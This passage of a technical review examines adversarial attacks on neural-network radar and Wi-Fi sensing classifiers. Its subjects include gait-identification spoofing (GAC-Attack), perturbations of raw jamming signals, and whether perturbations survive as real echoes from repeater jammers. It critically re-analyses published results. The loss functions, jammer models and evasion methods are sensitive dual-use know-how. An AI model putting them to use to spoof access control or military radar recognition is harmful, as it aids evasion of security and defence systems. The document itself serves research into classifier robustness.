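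The network classified hospital patients as walking, lying in bed, turning over or showing no vital signs, a state the experimenters recorded in an empty room. It classified 92% of the windows correctly. A white-box attack with the basic iterative method (BIM), essentially PGD without the random start, reduced accuracy on the "no vital signs" windows from 97% to 11%. In one example, the network labelled such a window "lying on bed", an error that could be fatal in a real monitoring system.

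The fall of about 85 percentage points applies only to the empty room; average accuracy under attack across the four states was 42%. Yang and colleagues limited the perturbation to a different share of the signal's standard deviation for each state, and accuracy was lower where the limit was larger. Accuracy was 11% for the empty room (limit 36%), 32% for walking (34%), 56% for turning over (15%) and 69% for lying still (4%). Because the limits differed, the experiment cannot show which activity is inherently easiest to disguise.

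Ozbulak and colleagues later reported black-box attacks in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*. The inputs were recordings of 50 range-Doppler frames each, rather than micro-Doppler spectrograms. Each frame plots echo strength against distance and speed at one moment. The dataset has 2,347 recordings of nine people performing six hand gestures, such as a left swipe or a thumbs-up.

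Ozbulak and colleagues trained three networks. The smallest, with about 650,000 weights, was a convolutional network whose filters span time as well as the two axes of each frame. The second was a ResNeXt, a residual network with 8.1 million weights, and the third combined a convolutional network with a recurrent one. They split the recordings by person and tested each network on people who were not in its training data. Test accuracy was only 67% to 74%.

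All the attacks were targeted, and the attacker had one second of computing time for each recording. The table gives BIM's success rates for each network on which the attacker computed the perturbation.

| What the attacker has | Computed on the small network | Computed on the ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 100% |
| The same design, trained on other people | 79% | 35% |
| A different design, trained on the same people | 35% | 28% |
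| A different design, trained on other people | 30% | 19% |

The 19% success rate is barely above chance, since with six gestures an attack that made the classifier answer at random would hit its chosen class 17% of the time. The time limit partly explains this weakness, because each gradient takes longer to compute on the larger network, so the attacker can take fewer steps. Perturbations from both networks also transferred to the recurrent one, at rates between 24% and 38%, and the researchers found no sign that its design made it safer.

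### Which moments matter

They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that produces the target label. The attack concentrated its changes in certain frames. To test whether the network relied on those frames, they replaced each frame in turn with a neutral one and measured how much the score of the correct gesture changed. The frames whose replacement changed the score most were also the ones the attack had changed most. Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting the parts of an input that drive a network's decision, tended to highlight the same frames.

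Some of this agreement is expected, since the attack and Grad-CAM both use gradients from the same network. The replacement test is better evidence because it uses no gradients.

An attack can also work through less important frames, but it needs much larger changes there. Many gestures took fewer than 50 frames, and the experimenters' software filled the gap with copies of a neutral frame. When they perturbed only this filler, the white-box attack still succeeded 84% of the time on the small network and 74% on the ResNeXt. The median L2 norm was 3.3 on the small network, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary attack, and 3.1 on the ResNeXt, compared with 0.2.

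The attacker can compute the filler once and reuse it, and it transferred better than the ordinary attack in most of the black-box tests. But the filler contains no echo. The receiver's software generates it, so nobody could alter it by changing the signal that reaches the radar.

Ozbulak and colleagues' work is now mainly of historical interest. Later studies, such as *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024), tested transfer on micro-Doppler signatures themselves.

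### GAC-Attack

*Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes the most detailed attack on spectrograms so far. It considers a radar system that identifies people by their walk, for instance to control access to a building. The attacker wants the system to identify Alice as Cindy and has no access to its neural network. This is a targeted black-box attack, which is the hardest combination.

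Six volunteers each walked towards and away from an indoor radar ten times. The radar operated at 3.1 to 4.8 GHz, and the recordings gave 4,755 false-colour spectrograms, each covering about one second. Yang and Yang trained seven networks on them, four designed for photographs (ResNet50, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGGNet16) and three from radar research (MSF-Net, Deform-DCGAN and MF-CNN). The networks identified the walker correctly in 95% to 99% of the test spectrograms. Yang and Yang then used each network in turn as the surrogate and tested the resulting perturbations on all seven. The perturbations could change each colour value by at most 16/255 and were computed in 200 steps of up to 2/255.

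GAC-Attack (for "gradient guidance and adaptive cropping") starts from a version of FGSM with momentum. Each step follows a running total of past gradients, so a single erratic gradient has less effect on the search. This version of FGSM alone had an average success rate of 20.5%.

The first addition deals with the similarity of human gaits. On its way from Alice to Cindy, a perturbation can easily end up at Bob. Yang and Yang therefore use a loss that takes account of the other people as well as the target $t$:

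$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln q_t \;-\; \lambda\sum_c \ln p_c\,\ln q_c$$

Here $q_c$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to person $c$ for the altered spectrogram, and $p_c$ is the probability it gives on average for genuine spectrograms of the target. These averages are called soft labels, because they record how much the target resembles everyone else. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. The attack lowers $\mathcal{L}$, and the first term then simply raises the target's probability. (The printed update rule adds the gradient of this loss instead of subtracting it, which would drive the spectrogram away from the target. This must be a slip, given the results.)

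The second term uses soft labels, weighting each person by the negative logarithm of their probability. Suppose that genuine spectrograms of Cindy get probabilities of 0.90 for Cindy, 0.09 for Bob and 0.01 for Dan. An ordinary soft-label loss would use these probabilities as weights, so Dan would hardly count. The negative logarithms reverse the order, giving weights of 0.11, 2.4 and 4.6. Since the loss falls as $q_c$ gets smaller, the attack puts the most weight on lowering $q_c$ for the people who least resemble the target. Average success drops from 35.5% to 31.5% without the soft-label term and to 31.7% with ordinary weights, so nearly all the benefit comes from the logarithms.

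The next addition, gradient correction, changes the direction of each step. The program picks one of the other people at random, computes the gradient for that person, scales it to unit length and subtracts it from the gradient for the target. The step then leads towards Cindy and away from, say, Bob. Without this correction, the result is 2 percentage points lower. Every 20 steps the program also adds random noise to the gradient to get the search out of dead ends, which raises the result by 1 point.

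Local cropping is meant to improve transfer. Yang and Yang argue that the details that distinguish one walker from another lie in small patches of the spectrogram where the arms and legs swing, and that different networks all have to use those patches. A perturbation that spreads over the whole picture partly exploits quirks of the surrogate. So at each step the program does the following:

1. It takes the gradient from the previous step and keeps the pixels where it is largest. (The paper describes the cut-off in two incompatible ways, which keep either 40% or 60% of the pixels.)
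2. It groups these pixels into connected regions and chooses the three with the largest total gradient.
3. It cuts a window around the strongest pixel of each region. The window is wide where the gradient is spread out and narrow where it is concentrated.
4. It blanks out everything outside the window and gives the surrogate the three cropped pictures along with the full one.

The gradient comes from the combined loss for all four images. The attack success rate is 30.9% without cropping, 32.4% with one window, and 34.2% with two. A fourth window adds almost nothing.

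In Yang and Yang's examples, the changes cluster on and around the bright band of the main echo. This is useful for understanding the networks, but it makes the same changes harder to produce with a real signal, because a change of a given number of decibels takes the most power where the echo is already strong.

### What the average contains

GAC-Attack's average success rate is 35.5%, compared with 28.5% for the best of seven rival methods, a dynamic-loss attack (Dl). The average covers all 49 pairings of a surrogate with a target network. Seven of these are white-box attacks, in which the surrogate and target are the same network, and they succeed 97% to 100% of the time.

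The published matrix of results allows a recalculation without them. In the other 42 pairings, GAC-Attack succeeds 24.5% of the time on average and Dl 17.6%. The lead of about seven points survives, but an attacker who cannot get hold of the network should expect to fail three times out of four. (The complete matrix averages 35.2%. The small difference from 35.5% comes from MF-CNN, which averages 35.5% as a surrogate in the matrix and 37.4% in the summary table.)

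The 24.5% figure averages very different cases. Perturbations computed on ResNet50 fool ResNet18, its smaller relative, 71.3% of the time, but they fool MSF-Net, one of the radar designs, only 16.7% of the time. Random guessing among the six people would give the same rate, though MSF-Net may not have been guessing. Yang and Yang report only targeted success, so in the other 83% of cases it could have named the right person or another wrong one. Perturbations computed on MSF-Net fool ResNet50 in 2.0% of cases.

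Averaging the matrix by type of network gives a clearer picture of where the method helps:

| Surrogate and target | GAC-Attack | Dl |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph network to photograph network | 46.0% | 28.7% |
| Photograph network to radar network | 15.1% | 15.5% |
| Radar network to photograph network | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Radar network to radar network | 30.1% | 29.5% |

Nearly all the improvement is in attacks on photograph networks. When the target is a radar network, GAC-Attack does no better than Dl, and an older method called CFM beats both in attacks from photograph networks on radar networks, with 18.2%. This casts some doubt on the idea behind the cropping, because a method that concentrated on features of gait that every network must use should also help against radar networks.

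The grouping supports only limited conclusions, because there are just three radar networks and they behave differently. MF-CNN is a fairly good surrogate for the photograph networks, with rates of 21% to 26%, while the other two are nearly useless, with rates of 2% to 4%.

The success rate also depends heavily on the size limit. Halving the limit from 16/255 to 8/255 lowers the overall average to 21%. If same-model attacks still succeed nearly every time at that size, the rate between different networks is only about 8%. Doubling the limit from 16/255 to 32/255 raises the overall average to 42% but makes the changes more visible.

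Yang and Yang repeated the experiment on a smaller set of 835 spectrograms in which the same number of people also ran, jumped, crawled, crept and threw punches. They report averages of 32.1% for GAC-Attack and 28.1% for CFM, the second-best method on this set. But the matrix printed for this result is identical to one printed for the version without cropping in the first experiment, so readers cannot recalculate the average with the same-model attacks excluded.

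### Altered colours

GAC-Attack adds its perturbation to the false-colour image of the spectrogram. A colour map converts each echo power into a red, a green and a blue value, so every pixel in a genuine image has a colour from the map. The attack changes the three values separately, so most of the colours it produces are not in the map and correspond to no echo power.

Jet is a rainbow colour map common in engineering software. If a pixel in a jet spectrogram is halfway between blue and cyan, an attacker can reach 9,537 colours by changing red, green and blue by up to 16 levels each. Only nine of them, including the original, are among the map's 256 colours. On an 80 dB scale, those nine cover 1.25 dB in either direction, compared with 5 dB for the same limit on a grey picture. A limit of 16/255 therefore does not correspond to a fixed change in the radar signal, and most of the colours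 it allows here could never appear in a spectrogram drawn with jet.

The classifier's own software creates the colours, so an outsider could alter them only by breaking into that software between the colouring step and the network. Anyone with that access could probably just change the label the classifier reports. A designer can also skip the colouring step and give the network the decibel values directly.

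Even a perturbation that stayed on the colour map might not correspond to any signal, since neighbouring columns of a spectrogram share most of their samples and cannot change independently. When Yang and Yang add noise, the attack's success rate hardly changes until the noise is only 10 dB below the signal, when it falls to 32.5%. But they add the noise to the spectrogram after perturbing it, so the test shows that the perturbation tolerates noise in the image, not whether a radar could receive a signal that produces it.

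Timing is also a problem, because the attack can start only when the spectrogram is complete, after the walker has taken the steps it depicts. GAC-Attack then computes a separate perturbation for each spectrogram, which takes between 0.8 and 4.9 seconds depending on the surrogate.

### Shared recordings

The data split also helps the attacks. Yang and Yang cut the recordings into heavily overlapping windows and picked the test windows at regular intervals from the same sequence. They spaced the windows out to limit the overlap, but a test spectrogram could still closely resemble some training spectrograms because they came from the same walk.

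They checked this in an additional experiment, training the networks on the first eight groups of recordings and testing them on the last two. Accuracy without any attack fell from 95–99% to 72–84%, so the original accuracy figures were considerably too high. The attack succeeded more often, averaging 46.8% against 36.7% for Dl. If same-model attacks again succeeded nearly every time, the success rate between different networks would be about 38%.

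Yang and Yang take this as evidence that their method does not depend on the easier split. The ranking of the methods supports that reading, but the success rate is probably higher simply because a network that often identifies walkers with low confidence is easier to perturb into outputting a chosen identity.

In both splits, every surrogate was trained on the same recordings as its target, made with the same radar in the same campaign. A real impostor would have to collect recordings of Cindy's walk and train a surrogate on those. In Ozbulak and colleagues' gesture experiments, training the surrogate on different people cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 79% for one network and to 35% for another, even though the design stayed the same. A gait classifier must be trained on the people it identifies, so that test is impossible here, but an experimenter could train the surrogate on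 recordings from another day, room or radar. Until someone does, 24.5% is best read as the success rate of an attacker who has the defender's training data.

### Drones, birds and vehicles

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a computed attack on a micro-Doppler classifier that separates drones from birds, or on one that recognises motor vehicles. Robustness studies in this area use ordinary disturbances. For example, Mustafa and colleagues degraded their drone and bird spectrograms with noise.

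The closest work on road users is a simulation of pedestrians and cyclists in *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals* (Loupa, Argyriou and Liu, 2025). The classifier uses reflections of a signal from someone else's Wi-Fi transmitter. To defeat the classifier, the transmitter inserts false frequency shifts into its own signal, which smear the spectrogram and reduce accuracy from 88.5% to below 10%. The attack changes the radio signal rather than the spectrogram's pixels, but the shifts are neither calculated from the classifier's gradients nor kept small, so it is closer to jamming than to an adversarial perturbation.

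The results for gait may not carry over to drones. Two walkers' spectrograms differ in fine detail, whereas a drone's can contain evenly spaced lines from its rotors, which no bird produces. On a 256-level grey scale spanning 80 dB, a line 20 dB above its background is 64 levels brighter, so an attacker limited to changes of 16 levels could neither erase it nor draw a convincing one. However, a network trained to separate drones from birds may not depend on those lines, in which case a small perturbation could still cause an error. A small perturbation made a network confuse the An-26 and the Yak-42, even though the Yak-42 is about 50% longer.

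## Why a computed perturbation may not survive as a radar echo

The attacks described so far changed the classifier's input directly. An opponent outside the radar has to cause those changes with a signal at the antenna, and the receiver filters, aligns and rescales that signal before it reaches the classifier. A camera passes a printed perturbation to an image classifier fairly directly. Gao and colleagues point out that a radar perturbation has to take the form of coherently accumulated echo energy, and they list this as an open problem. Working backwards from the classifier's input shows what conditions each processing step places on the perturbation.

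### Strength and phase

Normalisation is usually the last processing step before the classifier, so an attacker converting a perturbation back into a radar echo has to undo it first. In the linear example, the profile had unit energy and the perturbation changed each cell by 0.01. An An-26 that fills 63 cells then has a typical amplitude of $1/\sqrt{63}$, or 0.13, per cell, so the change is about 8% of the local echo. The attacker has to keep the perturbation at that proportion while the echo's absolute strength varies with distance and viewing angle. Normalisation also cancels any part of the perturbation that only scales up the whole profile.

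The step before normalisation is harder to undo. The classifier receives magnitudes, but echoes add as waves before the receiver takes the magnitude. If a cell's own echo has amplitude $A$ and the added echo has amplitude $a$ and relative phase $\varphi$, the result is

$$\left|A + a\,e^{j\varphi}\right| = \sqrt{A^2 + a^2 + 2Aa\cos\varphi} \;\approx\; A + a\cos\varphi \quad \text{when } a \ll A$$

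An added echo with one tenth the amplitude of the target's echo in a cell raises the cell's magnitude by 10% if the two are in phase and lowers it by 10% if they are half a cycle apart. It changes the magnitude by only 0.5% if they are a quarter of a cycle apart. The attacker therefore has to know the phase of the target's echo in each cell, even though the classifier never uses that phase.

Moving the source of the added echo by $\Delta R$ towards or away from the radar, relative to the target, changes the relative phase by $4\pi\Delta R/\lambda$. At 10 GHz the wavelength is 3 cm, so a movement of 2.5 mm halves the effect, and a movement of 7.5 mm reverses the phase and turns every intended increase into a decrease.

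In the linear example, a perturbation confined to the An-26's 63 cells moved the score by 0.04. If all the added echoes are 7.5 mm out of place, the score moves by the same amount in the wrong direction. If the phase is wrong by a different random amount in each cell, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by 0.0035, less than a tenth of the intended shift.

Phase matters much less in empty range cells, because the added echo has no other echo to interfere with. An attacker who cannot control phase could put the perturbation in those cells, but it would appear as echoes in front of or behind the target.

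### Timing, pulse compression and viewing angle

With a bandwidth of 400 MHz, one range cell corresponds to a delay of 2.5 nanoseconds. Half a cycle at 10 GHz lasts 0.05 nanoseconds, so a timing error of only a fiftieth of a range cell can reverse the perturbation's effect. Yuan and colleagues' method allows for errors in position and amplitude, but it is not obvious that either allowance covers a phase error, which can change the perturbation's sign.

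Pulse compression is linear, so in principle an attacker can produce a chosen change in each cell by adding delayed and scaled copies of the radar's own pulse. The attacker has to know the pulse and place each copy in the right part of its cell. A compressed pulse has roughly the shape $\sin(\pi u)/(\pi u)$, where $u$ is the distance from its peak in cells. If the peak falls exactly on one cell's sampling point, the pulse is zero at all the others. If it falls midway between two, each receives 64% of the amplitude, and the next cell on either side receives 21% with the opposite sign. This spreading easily blurs a perturbation that needs different changes in neighbouring cells.

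A signal that does not resemble the pulse survives less well, because the filter spreads it over many range cells instead of compressing it into a peak. The radar can also change its bandwidth, which changes the size of the cells, so Gao and colleagues want perturbations that work at several resolutions.

A perturbation fitted to the phases in each cell would soon be out of date, because those phases change with viewing angle. In the earlier example of two scattering centres 5 m apart, a turn of only 0.15 degrees reverses their relative phase. An aircraft crossing the line of sight at 200 m/s, 50 km away, turns that far relative to the radar in about 0.7 seconds, even if it flies straight.

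A simulation of radio communications suggests how much ignoring phase can weaken an attack. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker who transmits a perturbation to a receiver that identifies 11 types of radio modulation. The radio channel changes the amplitude and phase of each sample on the way. A white-box attack that ignored these changes had almost no effect at low power. The attack worked when they multiplied each sample by the complex conjugate of the channel's response, which cancels the phase shift. But a perturbation corrected for one receiver did not fool another in a different place. The simulation also made the generous assumption that the attacker was perfectly synchronised with the signal.

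### Spectrograms that match no signal

Attacks on micro-Doppler classifiers face an additional problem, because many altered spectrograms could not have come from any signal. For example, a signal of 1,000 complex samples, cut into 100-sample stretches that start every 25 samples, gives 37 stretches with 100 frequencies each. The short-time Fourier transform, whose squared magnitude is the spectrogram, therefore has 3,700 complex values, all computed from the same 1,000 samples. An attacker who edits these values independently can produce a set that no 1,000-sample signal would give.

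*Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (2021) calls a set of transform values consistent if some signal produces it and inconsistent otherwise. Inverting an inconsistent set still yields a signal, but that signal's transform differs from the set that was inverted. The consistent sets form a 1,000-dimensional subspace of a 3,700-dimensional space, and the inverse transform discards whatever lies outside it, as *Consistent ICA* (2020) explains. A random change to the 3,700 values would on average keep 1,000/3,700, or 27%, of its energy, though a calculated change may keep more or less.

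The same restriction applies to the magnitudes, though they do not form a subspace. To brighten a single pixel, an attacker needs a tone lasting 100 samples. The next stretch contains 75 of those samples, so the neighbouring pixel brightens too. *Differentiable Consistency Constraints for Improved Deep Speech Enhancement* (2018) gives an example from speech processing, in which making an edited transform consistent substantially changed the spectrogram.

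A perturbed spectrogram also lacks the phase needed to convert it back into a waveform. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by perturbing the complex transform instead of the spectrogram image. The program stores the transform's real and imaginary parts as separate numbers. At each step it converts them into a false-colour image, feeds the image to the network, and backpropagates the gradient through the colour mapping to the stored numbers. After the last step it applies the inverse transform and subtracts the original signal, which leaves the waveform of the perturbation.

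This recovers a waveform but does not guarantee that the waveform will still fool the classifier. The network's input contains only magnitudes, so the gradient changes the magnitude of each complex value but not its phase. The original phases may no longer be consistent with the edited magnitudes, and the algorithm does nothing to enforce consistency. Ma and colleagues do not make clear whether they measured success on the edited transform or on a new spectrogram of the recovered waveform. A safer approach would be to adjust the signal's samples directly and compute the transform at every step, so that every spectrogram considered belongs to an actual signal.

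The attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on the surrogate networks used to compute it. When it was tried on a different network, the success rate averaged 59% across 20 surrogate-target pairs. Nine of the 20 rates were exactly 67%, and none was higher. There were only three classes, so a network that gave every signal the same label would be wrong 67% of the time, assuming equal class sizes. Many of the perturbations may therefore have made the target network assign every signal to one class.

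Ma and colleagues studied an easier task than disguising a target. They simulated three kinds of radar pulse, which a receiver used a classifier to identify. The attacker was the radar's own operator, who can alter the waveform before transmitting it. An aircraft, by contrast, has to add its perturbation to an echo whose phase it may not know.

### Expectation over transformation

The standard reply to such uncertainty is the averaging described earlier for misplaced range-profile perturbations, extended to other kinds of distortion. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the general method for photographs and called it expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of plausible distortions $t$ and solves

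$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big] < \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original, $x'$ is the altered version, $y_t$ is the class the attacker wants, and $d$ measures how different the two look after distortion. The program cannot compute the average exactly, so at each step it draws a batch of random distortions, computes the gradient through each one, and uses the mean gradient to update $x'$. The distortions must therefore be differentiable or have a differentiable approximation.

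Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different positions, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, something else incorrect 16 times and a turtle twice. A baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. They had modelled the lighting, camera noise and printing errors only crudely, so the distribution of transformations does not have to be exact. But the method does not guarantee that a perturbation will work outside the chosen distribution, and a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation.

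Whether a stronger perturbation can make up for phase error depends on how precisely the attacker knows the added echo's relative range. At 10 GHz, an uncertainty of $\pm 2.5$ mm produces a phase error $\varphi$ between $-60$ and $+60$ degrees. The perturbation's effect is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, so if all errors in that range are equally likely, the average effect is $\sin(60°)/(\pi/3)$, or 83%, of the ideal. Making the perturbation about 20% stronger compensates for this loss. If the uncertainty is $\pm 7.5$ mm, every phase is equally likely and the average effect is zero at any strength.

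If the phase between the added echo and the existing one is unknown, an added echo with one tenth of the existing amplitude raises the cell's average amplitude by only 0.25%, compared with 10% when the two are in phase. Raising the average by 10% without knowing the phase takes an added echo with about 62% of the existing amplitude, which requires nearly 40 times the power. Even then, the cell's amplitude on any one pulse could be anywhere from 38% lower to 62% higher. Expectation over transformation can find a compromise among moderate errors, but it cannot make up for not knowing the phase.

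### An attack on raw radar samples

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed application of the method to radar. It attacks networks that classify types of jamming, not targets. The networks read raw baseband samples, the complex numbers a receiver records before pulse compression. All the data were simulated, with 1,000 signals for each of ten types of jamming and 2,000 samples per signal.

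The attack limits the change in each value to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. In each of 20 steps, the program makes ten distorted copies of the signal. It cuts each copy at random into three segments, shifts every segment in time by up to 2% of its length, and then either rotates the segment's phase by a random angle or adds noise about as strong as the signal. The program averages the ten gradients and combines the result with momentum from earlier steps to compute the next change.

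Xing and colleagues trained four convolutional networks, three recurrent networks and two transformers, each of which identified at least 98% of the test signals correctly. They used each network as a surrogate for attacking the other eight, which gave 72 transfer paths. Their untargeted attack succeeded 67.01% of the time on average across these paths, compared with 56.65% for the best of eight rival methods. The choice of surrogate made a bigger difference than this 10.36-point gap, with average success ranging from 50% to 80%. All the methods had difficulty transferring from convolutional networks to transformers, but their attack succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 34% for the best rival.

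Most of this gain seems to come from making the surrogate less sensitive to long patterns, not from the physical realism of the distortions. When the program did not cut the signal into segments, average success was 47%, only three or four points above a plain momentum attack. With three segments it was 67%. But a simple radio path applies a single delay and phase rotation to the whole signal, so it would not produce three segments with unrelated phases.

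Xing and colleagues also tested tolerance to distortion, starting with 256 perturbed signals that already fooled the network. All 256 still fooled it after time shifts of up to 30 samples or any phase rotation, while the success rates of rival methods dropped to about 72% in some cases. Under added noise, the success rate fell along with the network's accuracy on unperturbed signals.

These tests shifted and rotated the jamming signal and the perturbation together, so the network received $T(x+\delta)$, where $T$ is the shift and rotation. That suits a jammer that transmits both as one waveform. When the perturbation is instead an echo added to an aircraft's own reflection, $T$ affects only the perturbation, and the radar receives $x + T\delta$. This difference is decisive for a range profile, because rotating the phase of the whole signal by half a cycle changes no magnitudes, but rotating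 only the perturbation reverses its effect.

The other physical check simulated pulse compression for one type of jamming, which creates several false targets. The perturbation left the highest peak unchanged but raised the background by 5.8 dB, nearly quadrupling its power. Xing and colleagues consider this acceptable because many radars set their detection threshold relative to the local noise. But the higher threshold could hide weak echoes, and an operator might notice the change. Also, if a classifier used the compressed profile as input, the perturbation it received would be very different from the one computed for the raw samples.

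Computing the perturbation took 0.8 seconds per signal, but the researchers say a real engagement requires a response within microseconds. They also did not account for echoes arriving by several paths or for Doppler spread, and they have not yet tested the attack with real transmitters.

### Perturbation and imitation

An attacker who can shape the radar's input may not need an adversarial perturbation. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes sensing as a chain: an event produces a signal, the sensor turns the signal into a measurement, software extracts features, and a classifier infers the event. In these terms, an adversarial perturbation keeps the measurement close to that of the real event and exploits an error in the classifier, while imitation, which the paper calls a physical deepfake, reproduces the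 measurement of a different event.

An attack can succeed to three degrees. The weakest is to obtain the desired label, the next is to reproduce the features, and the strongest is to match the whole measurement to within its normal noise. A targeted perturbation is designed only to obtain the label. If an attacker instead succeeds in imitating the whole measurement, the features and the label follow without any knowledge of the classifier.

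The experiments concern Wi-Fi signals used to detect human activity in a room. The attacker replayed recordings of five activities through an electronically switched reflecting panel while nothing in the room moved. The classifier was 92% accurate on genuine activity. It gave the attacker's intended label 58% of the time when the attacker had measured the panel's effect with an extra antenna in the same room, and 34% of the time when the attacker relied on a replica of the setup in another room, compared with 20% by chance. The attacker did not need the classifier's weights, but had to know how the panel changed the signal at the receiver.

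For a radar target, the two approaches require different knowledge and different amounts of power:

| | Adversarial perturbation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Its weights, or a surrogate similar enough for transfer | Nothing |
| Receiver's processing | Every step that affects the classifier's input | Enough to match what the radar measures |
| Attacker's own echo | Amplitude and phase in each cell, at the current angle | The same, to cancel it; less if the false signal can drown it out |
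| The other target's signal | Usually only examples for training a surrogate | A recording or accurate model at a plausible angle |
| Added energy | Small compared with the target's echo | Usually comparable with the echo or greater |

The difference in energy can be large. To turn one complex range profile into another of equal energy, the attacker has to add the difference between them. If the profiles are uncorrelated, that difference has twice the energy of the target's own echo. The perturbation in the linear example had 0.0256 times the echo's energy, so imitation would take nearly 80 times as much. (An attacker who only has to match the magnitudes can save some of this by choosing the phases well.)

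Imitation is still the more natural choice for an attacker who knows aircraft well but knows little about the opponent's software. An air force can measure its own aircraft from many angles and may have access to the type it wants to imitate, but it is unlikely to obtain the weights of a hostile radar's classifier. A better classifier might also defeat the perturbation, while detecting a good imitation requires another measurement, such as a view from a second radar.

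## Adding signals with a jammer or transmitter

A transmitter gives an attacker the most direct control over what a radar receives. It can send more power than the target reflects and time its signals to appear at chosen distances. But jammers confused radars long before radars used neural networks, so an adversarial perturbation is worthwhile only if it achieves something the same jammer could not do more simply.

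### How a repeater creates false peaks

Suppression jamming floods the receiver with noise. Deception jamming feeds it false information that draws attention away from the real targets, as Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025) put it in a survey of countermeasures. Many modern deception jammers are repeaters. A repeater digitises the radar's incoming pulse, stores it in a fast memory and transmits altered copies, each with its own delay $\tau_i$, strength $A_i$ and phase $\phi_i$. If $s(t)$ is the pulse, the output is

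$$J(t) = \sum_i A_i\,e^{j\phi_i}\,s(t-\tau_i)$$

Xing and colleagues use a similar model, built from segments of the pulse, for jamming that creates many false targets at once.

The radar's matched filter compresses each copy into a spike as narrow as a real scattering centre's. A copy that arrives $\tau$ seconds after the echo produces a peak $c\tau/2$ further away, so with a bandwidth of 400 MHz a delay of 25 nanoseconds puts a false peak ten range cells behind the jammer. Because a repeater cannot copy a pulse before receiving it, it can create a peak in front of itself only by sending a stored copy before the next pulse arrives. This works only if the radar's pulses are predictable.

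A copy delayed by more than one range cell appears separately from the real echo. *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (2024) assumes this in its simulations of range-gate pull-off, in which a false return drifts steadily away from the target to mislead the radar's tracking software. With a shorter delay, the copy merges with the target's echo, and their relative phase determines whether the peak grows or shrinks.

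Compression also lets the repeater use much less power than a noise jammer. The filter increases the power of a matching pulse relative to noise by a factor equal to the bandwidth times the pulse length. This factor is 32,000 for a simulated radar with a 320 MHz bandwidth and 100-microsecond pulses. A noise jammer spread over the same band would need about 32,000 times the power of a single copy to raise the profile to the height of that copy's peak.

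Distance favours the jammer too, because its signal travels only one way. When the distance to the radar doubles, the jamming falls to a quarter of its power and the target's echo to a sixteenth. A repeater that amplifies whatever it receives by a fixed factor doesn't gain this advantage, because its input also weakens with distance. At a given viewing angle, its signal stays in constant proportion to the echo. That would suit an adversarial perturbation, which has to arrive at the right strength relative to the target's echo.

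### The vulnerable-range-cell attack

Du, Cong and co-workers designed their 2022 range-profile attack for a deception jammer. It adds pulses to only a few range cells. Slight changes to every cell are difficult to turn into a signal, and Gao and colleagues point out that the background around a moving target changes quickly. They prefer to perturb only the cells that the target occupies.

A few strong pulses are also preferable because they raise a cell's amplitude whatever their phase. A weak added echo can raise or lower the amplitude depending on its phase, which the attacker may not know. If the added echo has five times the amplitude of the existing one, the cell ends up at between four and six times its original amplitude.

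The program chooses the cells by differential evolution, a trial-and-error search that needs only the network's output and no gradient. In the standard version it begins with a set of random candidates, each of which here would be a list of range cells and pulse amplitudes. It creates a new candidate by taking an existing one and adding a scaled difference between two others:

$$v = x_a + F\,(x_b - x_c)$$

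The program mixes some of the entries of $v$ into an older candidate and tests the result on the network. If the result lowers the probability of the correct class more than the older candidate does, it replaces that candidate. The search takes large steps at first, when the candidates are far apart, and smaller steps as they gather around promising cells. Testing every combination would be slow, because there are about seven million ways to choose five of the 63 cells that an An-26 fills, even before considering amplitudes.

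Changing so few cells can take much more energy than changing all of them. In the linear classifier described earlier, every weight has a magnitude of 1/16 and a typical score is about 0.06. An attacker who uses all 256 cells can cancel that score by changing each one by 0.004, which takes about 24 dB less energy than the profile contains. With only five cells, the attacker has to change each one by 0.2, which takes 51 times as much energy. That change is also larger than the typical amplitude of the An-26's cells, 0.13.

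If the classifier instead gives those five cells weights of 1/4, a change of 0.05 in each is enough, and the added energy falls to 19 dB below the profile's. A low-energy attack therefore depends on the network relying heavily on a few cells. But 0.05 is well below 0.13, so phase matters again. A low-energy attack can ignore phase only if the vulnerable cells happen to be ones where the target's echo is faint.

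Du and co-workers tested the attack on AlexNet, ResNet, DenseNet and InceptionNet, four convolutional designs originally developed to recognise photographs. The targets were again the Yak-42, the An-26 and the Cessna Citation. In the example that Gao and colleagues reproduce, pulses in selected cells make a network label an An-26 as a Cessna. The An-26 is about 9 m longer, and adding a few peaks does not shorten its profile. A recogniser that measured length properly would not have confused the two, so the attack evidently exploits a weakness in the network.

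According to Gao and colleagues, the attack has white-box and black-box versions, both targeted and untargeted. They give no success rates, so their account doesn't show how much less effective the attack is without access to the network's internals. Differential evolution needs the network's outputs for a great many inputs, which a hostile radar would not provide. In practice, the attacker would have to run the search on a surrogate network and rely on the result transferring to the real one.

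The jamming pulses seem to have existed only in software, since the profiles were recordings. Gao and colleagues conclude that none of the radar attacks they review, including this one, has a reliable physical implementation. For the false peak to fall on the aircraft, a real repeater in the nose of an An-26 would have to return its copy of the radar signal within 0.16 microseconds, the time light takes to travel the length of the aircraft and back.

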